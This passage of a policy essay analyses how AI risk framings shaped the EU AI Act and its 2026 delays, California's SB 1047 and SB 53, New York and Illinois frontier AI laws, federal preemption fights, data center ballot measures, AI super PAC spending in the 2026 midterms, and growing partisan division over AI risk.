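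The survival framing probably influenced the content of the Act more than whether it was passed. The category of systemic risk took its final form after the pause letter, the extinction statement and President Biden's October 2023 order. CSIS says European negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark. Britain's government heard the same warnings and hosted the Bletchley summit but passed no AI law, whereas the EU already had a bill in progress that legislators could amend. Commercial interests explain much of the narrowing, since the governments that objected had domestic companies to protect.

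### Delays and a new ban

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. The code of practice requires outside evaluation of the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or its developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this requirement went beyond the Act, but Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group working on technical risks, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". Meta refused to sign the code.

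The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. High-risk uses such as hiring and policing now have until December 2, 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until August 2, 2028.

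Officials gave two reasons for the law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, quotes the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calling it a step toward "a more competitive European Union". The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier burden than expected to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

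The Act's rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, even though France, Germany and Italy had opposed them on grounds of competitiveness. The Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers in August 2026. The delayed rules were those written for present harms. Developers of general-purpose models had a code to follow, while sellers of hiring software were still waiting for standards. This suggests that missing standards determined which rules were delayed. Competitiveness better explains other changes, such as a weaker duty to train staff in AI and the extension of small-company exemptions to somewhat larger firms.

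Raposo (2026), who criticizes the Act's demands on high-risk systems, thinks even the competitiveness camp gained little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time.

The same law added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) links the ban on "nudification" to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had undressed people in photographs. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes the two members of Parliament who led the negotiations. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, praised the deal for promoting innovation and supporting startups. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed the ban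 and the protection of human dignity. They voted for the same text but praised different parts of it, so the deal was closer to a trade than to agreement on a single measure.

### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The think tank CSIS found that the bill went much further than the AI Act in regulating general-purpose models. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome at the time. In 2025 Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53.

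| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Preventing AI catastrophes before they happen | Transparency about catastrophic risks |
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some modified versions | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a safety plan, a way to shut models down, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, customer checks by computing providers | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), whistleblower protection |
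| Supporters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action, Bengio, Hinton, Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; Anthropic with reservations | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project, Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, several Democrats in Congress | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European standards to count instead |
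| Result | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 |

SB 1047 brought together people who fear extinction, a union defending its members' work and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. It also divided people who want AI regulated. Nancy Pelosi and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The legal scholar Paul Ohm notes in Jotwell that Narayanan and Kapoor cite the bill as an example of an overly aggressive safety law.

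Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message combined several framings. He began with an economic point, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also accepted much of the survival camp's case, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He added that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

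That last complaint follows the same reasoning as the AI Act's high-risk list, and France, Germany and Italy had used it ten months earlier against rules for general-purpose models. In each case, officials used an idea that suits the present-harms framing to oppose a measure aimed at catastrophe, which reverses the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Newsom did act on present harms that month, signing more than a dozen narrower AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes.

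Newsom's later conduct suggests that his objection that SB 1047 overlooked small and specialized models did not decide his veto. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection. It also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, its revenue test leaves out even more developers, and it has no rules for high-risk settings.

### Why SB 53 passed

The public framing shifted toward transparency before SB 53 passed. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which was published in June 2025 and made transparency central. Wiener's first bill had been the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and his second became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. But CSIS finds that SB 53 was the first of the American bills it studied to add loss of control to the listed risks, alongside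 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control. On this point, SB 53 was closer to the survival framing than the vetoed bill was.

The duties changed much more. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the obligations on computing providers. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement for outside evaluations, then removed it from the final text. CSIS takes this removal and a similar one in New York as a sign of how fragile such measures are when industry opposes them. The comparison is useful because the bill's author and framing stayed the same while the disputed duty disappeared. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have vetoed a version that kept it.

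Companies had also moved closer to what SB 53 required. In May 2024, leading AI firms promised at a summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law for large developers, and in August the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect. By September, SB 53 required little beyond what the largest companies had already promised or begun to do elsewhere. The effect of this shift is hard to separate from that of the bill's lighter duties, because legislators lightened them partly by copying what companies did.

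CSIS calls this process coevolution and attributes it to people as well as texts. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote Newsom's report and helped lead the European code's work on transparency. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the code. The same experts, companies and civil-society groups influenced AI policy in both Europe and California, so the two make poor independent tests of framing.

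Lighter duties and the companies' shift together explain the reversal better than the new framing does. Party politics may also have helped, since Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and Newsom, a Democrat, could present SB 53 as California stepping in. Talk of transparency probably helped the bill in one way, by letting Newsom sign a law on catastrophic risk without contradicting himself after rejecting an earlier one.

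### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after amendments brought it close to SB 53. The final version covers the same class of developer as SB 53. Legislators removed its whistleblower protections and a provision on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The distillation provision was probably a response to DeepSeek.

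Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Carson (2026) calls the act's annual independent audits a first in the nation. Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

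Speakers at the signing described the problem in different ways. Pritzker said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests" and that ordinary people would pay for the industry's lack of accountability. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a sponsor, joked that an AI taught to fish might empty the whole river, which illustrates the fear of losing control. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility, then compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) also quotes Pritzker on the growth and productivity that well-managed AI could bring.

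Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the ceremony. TechNet, an industry group, had objected that the audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective" judgments about safety. Similar opposition had removed outside evaluations in California the year before, so something other than the wording probably changed. The Illinois legislature voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Didech cited that model in his speech. Mythos is a plausible explanation, but Illinois also has far fewer AI companies than California.

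### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this kind of cooperation to people who disagree about whether near-term or long-term risks matter more. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law to describe groups endorsing the same measure for different reasons. They think such agreements suit cases in which nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem cannot wait. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with opposed philosophies supported.

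Stix and Maas suggest that such agreements on AI could cover norms for publishing risky research, limits on military uses, and protection against disinformation and manipulation. They also warn that these agreements are temporary and can break down when a new question exposes the old dispute. The worst result, in their view, is agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy. Their idea differs from Hajer's discourse coalition, which depends on a loose story, because they want a precise measure that people can support for different reasons.

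Transparency comes close to that worst result. Almost everyone favors it, but people want companies to disclose different things. Gebru and her co-authors asked for training data and model designs, so that outsiders could look for bias and uncompensated work. People who fear extinction mainly want safety plans and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires the second kind of disclosure, while a separate California law that Newsom signed in 2024 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Act covers both, requiring a summary of training content for general-purpose models and imposing safety duties on the largest ones. Legislators could satisfy both groups only by writing two different obligations.

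Incident reporting works better as a shared measure, provided the definition of an incident is broad enough. CSIS reports that the EU counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with deaths, cybersecurity breaches, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. A civil-rights lawyer and a researcher worried about runaway models can both use that system. The current American bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an arrest like that of Robert Williams in Detroit would fall far below them. People worried about present harms therefore have much less reason to defend incident reporting in the American laws than in the European one.

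Whistleblower protection looks like the easiest measure to agree on, because employees who report a biased product and those who report a dangerous model both need protection from being fired. Narayanan and Kapoor also support it, so it has backing from three of the four framings. CSIS describes it as cheap, effective and widely accepted. Yet SB 53 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, which leaves out most complaints about bias. New York dropped the protection from RAISE, possibly because the state's general labor law already shields many whistleblowers, but CSIS considers the removal a missed opportunity.

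## The alliances against federal preemption and data centers in the United States

California, New York and Illinois could pass laws on frontier AI only because Congress had not preempted them. In May 2025 House Republicans voted to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

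### The defeat of the moratorium

Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. CalMatters (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. They gave different reasons:

- Child safety: Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, said the Senate had done the right thing "for kids, for families".
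- Artists' rights: Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who helped lead the opposition, said senators had sided with "kids and content creators". Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.
- States' rights and consumer protection: State officials said the ban would undermine their authority. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes.
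- Corporate power: Davis and Steve Bannon called the ban a "clear giveaway to tech giants", according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). The Teamsters' president called it a disaster for working people.
- Catastrophic risk: Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban. A week later New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which the ban would have blocked.

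The groups all wanted the Senate to delete the preemption clause. They could make this demand without agreeing on a particular AI law, and each group got to keep the state laws it cared about. For example, a union that wanted limits on driverless trucks could join without discussing whether AI might cause human extinction.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to save the ban, had tied it to federal broadband money to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. He and Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child-safety laws, but it would still have stopped states from burdening the use of AI. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology warned this wording might invite many lawsuits. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. The Dallas Express quotes her saying the language was unacceptable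 to "those who need these protections the most".

The final count makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats and could pass the bill with 50 votes and the vice president's, so Cruz could lose only three Republican votes. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents once Blackburn had changed her mind. A fourth would have defeated the clause, and senators had little reason to defend an unpopular measure that was about to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle.

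Framing probably mattered most to Blackburn and the few Republicans who might have joined her. Arguments about children and musicians gave them a conservative reason to oppose a Republican measure. But Trump had said nothing specific about the ban, although his commerce secretary supported it, so Republicans could vote against the technology companies without defying the president. A clear instruction from him might have changed the result, whatever the opponents said about children.

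### Preemption after the vote

Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

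None of these steps is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) believes neither Trump nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. The pressure may still have weakened state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, which targeted discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the order with narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado and Utah. This overstates the order's effect in Colorado, where legislators had postponed the act months before the order. California, New York and Illinois kept their frontier AI laws,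 and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill despite an industry request for a veto.

The next attempt offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. A document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and raise the budget of the federal center that tests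 AI models from $15 million to $100 million a year.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some of the strongest objections came from groups that wanted federal safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection in return for preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written".

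Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public. They described it in several ways. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte stresses American leadership, Scott Peters presents the bill as a way to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", and Suhas Subramanyam speaks of "a four-alarm fire". Erin Houchin cites the break-in and says that guardrails help the country stay ahead of its adversaries.

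The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or laws that apply to everyone. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson objected that preemption would start at once while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. The bill also no longer included the three-year limit on preemption, so states would lose these powers permanently.

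On November 19, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan published an outline with "floor preemption" instead, meaning that the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. At the start of December 2026, the United States had an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement against state AI laws, but no act of Congress that overrode those laws.

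### What data center opponents share

The moratorium's opponents all had views about AI laws, but people can oppose a data center without having any view of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but objects to a higher electricity bill can join a neighbor who thinks AI will destroy humanity in asking a county board to refuse the permit. Stix and Maas's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement fits this case unusually well, because the demand is precise and its supporters don't need to agree on the reasons for it.

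Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) finds that worries about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted for years. Opposing data centers also gives people with broader worries about AI a way to act on them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

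On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost on 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) describes measures that would restrict where companies could build, or whether they could build at all, but not how anyone trains, tests or sells a model. Opponents in Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

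Such lopsided results across ten states are strong evidence that opposition to data centers wins local votes. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because these measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project.

Local arguments about cost have so far done little to produce rules on AI systems. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a fairly weak measure on the cost of electricity for AI. Such a measure fits the complaint, since making AI companies pay for their own electricity would solve a household's problem with its power bill without limiting what the companies train.

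Fewer data centers could still slow frontier AI by limiting computing power, as many people who fear extinction from AI want. But a town that rejects a data center cannot tell whether it would have been used to train a dangerous model or to store hospital records, and the company can try the next county. Elections are more promising because voters angry about data centers may choose a candidate who also supports frontier AI rules. Micah Lasher, who won the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, supports a moratorium on data centers and co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, as a state legislator. His record doesn't show, however, that local anger about data centers led him to support the RAISE Act.

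### Three groups of spenders in the midterms

Three networks spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table draws mainly on Gage's field guide.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | AI brings abundance, and regulation protects incumbents and helps China | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier laboratories need binding rules now | The problem is who controls AI |
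| Main demand | One federal law that overrides the states | Binding safety rules with support in both parties | Make the AI industry's political money toxic |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Spending to November 6 | $27.9 million, including allied groups | Part of a combined $44.4 million | Part of the same $44.4 million |
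| General election | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost | All 11 of its targets lost |

The largest fight was in the New York primary, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran against Lasher. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same safety law. A lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, so the attacks may have made him better known.

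The network then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Their largest expenditure in such a race supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Published spending totals differ widely because they cover different things:

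- The $50.7 million that Sledge reports is what Leading the Future and Public First spent on primaries alone.
- Gage's $72.3 million covers all AI-focused super PACs through November 6, using independent expenditures in federal filings.
- Stan's $79 million, from the writer Molly White's tracker, covers AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats.
- The $250 million in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes cryptocurrency companies. They account for about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI and matches the $79 million.

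Gage and Stan published within about a day of each other, so timing is unlikely to explain most of the $7 million gap between their totals. Their trackers probably count different committees or types of spending. In South Carolina, federal filings show $3.2 million in spending for Graham, while press reports give $4.8 million. Neither tracker covers everything the donors paid for. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, yet the filings show only $27.9 million in election spending for the whole pro-industry side. Unfulfilled pledges, issue advertising and overheads could each explain part of the difference. The election spending totals also exclude the $40 million that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit Public First Action, because Anthropic barred its use for elections.

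### Party and framing in the results

The populist groups' 11 wins do not prove that attacking corporate power works, because a Democratic wave may also explain them. The wins represent ten defeated candidates, since both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. AI was also not the only issue in the Ohio race, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, is hard to attribute to the wave.

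Public First provides a better test because it backed candidates in both parties with one broad goal and one source of money. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. Leading the Future had the opposite goal, but the Republicans it backed also lost competitive races, while Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won with its support. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. The comparison is rough because the districts differed in many ways, but a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the framing of the group that paid for the advertisements.

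Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an Ipsos poll described in Tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs, voters have other things on their mind*, AI was not the top concern when people named their own, and Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. These findings are compatible, because a voter can call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it and still care more about prices. The Ipsos poll also predates the last months of the campaign, when interest in AI may have grown.

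The evidence that framing decided congressional races is weak. The ballot measures provide stronger evidence that framing affected results, because voters were judging a data center rather than a party's candidate, and opponents of the data centers won almost everywhere. But the opponents campaigned on local drawbacks, so their success is little evidence of how voters would respond to warnings of extinction or calls for frontier AI rules.

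The industry and its opponents interpreted the elections differently. Leading the Future described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and said 2028 would show who cared. Sam Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, although it had lost the most expensive AI race of the year and most of its own Republican candidates. According to White's article, any group's overall record can be misleading because super PACs can spread small sums among candidates who are certain to win and then advertise a high success rate. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, claimed 86 wins in 93 races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

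Technology companies also argue for preemption on economic grounds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says that complying with many different state laws slows the adoption of AI. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster growth. The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, but the estimate is much less so, because nearly all of it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws delay adoption and how much productivity would rise if adoption were faster.

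### Where the allies part

Proposals to stop data center construction divide people who otherwise oppose the AI companies. Building unions want the work, and a Republican governor who fought the moratorium on state AI laws to protect her state's authority may use that authority to attract data centers. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the Senate vote by saying "This is how you take on big tech!" A politician can use that slogan to support a child-safety law without supporting a ban on new data centers. Public First's position is awkward too, since Anthropic needs data centers to train its models.

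The groups are more sharply divided over Anthropic's money. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money a political liability, while Public First depends on an AI company and its staff. Brad Carson leads ARI and also speaks for Public First, which makes it easy for opponents to portray resistance to preemption as one laboratory's project. The ban on spending Anthropic's gift on elections only partly answers this criticism, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for advocacy can direct other donors' money to campaigns. Guardrails Alliance itself takes money from AI companies' employees, so it distinguishes between the workers and the firms. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement*'s attack on Anthropic made it even harder for safety groups to treat the company as an ordinary ally.

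The hardest choice for opponents of preemption is whether to accept it in exchange for a federal standard. They gave up nothing by rejecting the 2025 moratorium, because it offered them no concessions. The Frontier Act offers audits, incident reports and a federal power to halt dangerous models, and some former opponents have changed their position. Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group, opposed the June draft and then endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. ARI welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill's preemption clause.

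Some groups would also give up more than others under the bill. Child-safety groups could accept it fairly easily because it leaves state protections for minors in place. Groups that worry about catastrophe would gain the most from its federal rules, but states could no longer set stricter rules on catastrophic risks. Illinois passed the country's first audit requirement only in 2026, and the July version of the bill would have barred every other state from adding a stronger one.

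Trahan's floor would remove much of this conflict by letting states keep stronger laws. It would also deny the industry most of what it wants from a federal bill, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Courts could take years to decide which state laws are "more protective". Democrats will control both chambers in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes for a law that both the White House and the technology companies could oppose.

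## Whether AI risk is becoming a partisan issue

If resisting AI rules becomes part of Republican identity, the Republican votes needed to override a presidential veto will be much harder to find. Party loyalty mattered less between 2019 and 2022, when states passed their first AI laws and few politicians knew their party's position on AI.

### Four triggers

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study that early period through a survey and four case studies. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. The parties largely agreed on whether to act. Of all respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI rather than wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about how to act, as 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans favored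 formal regulation. They also disagreed about police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

The response rate was about 2%, so legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to respond. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so a gap between the parties of less than roughly 18 points could be chance. The disagreements are therefore better established than the agreement. The survey also had no questions about extinction.

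Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, meaning features of a debate that can push legislators back to their party's usual position:

- Problem definition: Both parties worry about software that nobody can inspect. A bill about racial bias restarts an argument they were already having.
- Policy tools: Republicans often accept a duty to notify people, but many object to stricter mandates or a larger government staff.
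- Stakeholders: A hearing that sets business groups against civil-rights groups shows each party which side to take. Academic witnesses, or an industry that disagrees with itself, give a weaker signal.
- Policy subsystem: This is an area such as insurance or policing, with its own lobbyists and familiar arguments. A bill placed there inherits its quarrels.

AI touches so many policy areas that advocates can often choose which one a bill falls under. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing a new issue in whichever area is least divided. This differs from looking for a friendlier venue, because the same committee can treat a bill as a matter of either criminal justice or government technology.

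| Case | What the law required | Supporters' main argument | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the data behind pretrial risk scores | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Nearly unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Consent before AI reviews interview videos; later, reports on applicants' race | Privacy and transparency, then bias | Bipartisan, then opposed by some Republicans |
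| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Several risks, including bias | Democrats and some Republicans |

The two Colorado laws are the most useful comparison. Ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter. The witnesses may have swayed them, but so may the difference in who was being regulated, since conservatives who dislike regulating private insurers can still want to limit what the police and schools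 do.

### How an Idaho bill won over its critics

Courts use pretrial risk assessments to help decide whether to release a defendant. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in Idaho's House, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the scores let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen denied that the tools were racially biased. A lawyer representing the state's defense attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said it would block reform of a bail system that was already unfair to the poor.

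Chaney had changed his argument by his closing remarks at the same hearing. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," he said. An ACLU witness also described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. This moved the discussion from crime to the government's use of software, and interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

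The committee narrowly approved Idaho's H.B. No. 118, and Chaney then offered an amendment that replaced the original text. The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019) opens with a rule that all pretrial risk assessment tools "shall be transparent". The House passed the bill 66–2, with Hartgen in favor, the Senate passed it 33–0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 60–0. According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the law stops companies from using trade secrets to withhold information and lets defendants review the calculations behind their scores.

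Groups with very different politics supported Idaho's House Bill 118. The ACLU of Idaho presented it as a restriction on racially biased software (*HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm*, 2019). Haunschild, writing for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, rated it positively for making government more transparent (*House Bill 118*, 2019).

Other factors besides the new framing helped the bill. The amendment also removed the bill's hardest duty, the requirement to prove that a tool was unbiased. The bill also had a powerful business ally in the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill, so Republicans were hearing a request for regulation from an established industry.

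Jacobson and colleagues expect novel problems to divide the parties less than familiar ones. Losing control of an AI system is a highly novel problem, with no obvious connection to old disputes over race or policing. The proposed remedies may be more divisive, because licensing and a power to halt training are the kind of strong government intervention that Republicans in the survey resisted.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

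Public opinion on whether AI threatens humanity has divided along ideological lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals. The gap reversed and grew from three points to 17, almost entirely because liberals became more worried.

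The partisan divide over AI risk may be recent. In data from October 2025, Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. But he asked about 16 issues, including scams and misinformation, so the result doesn't show when liberals and conservatives diverged on extinction. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

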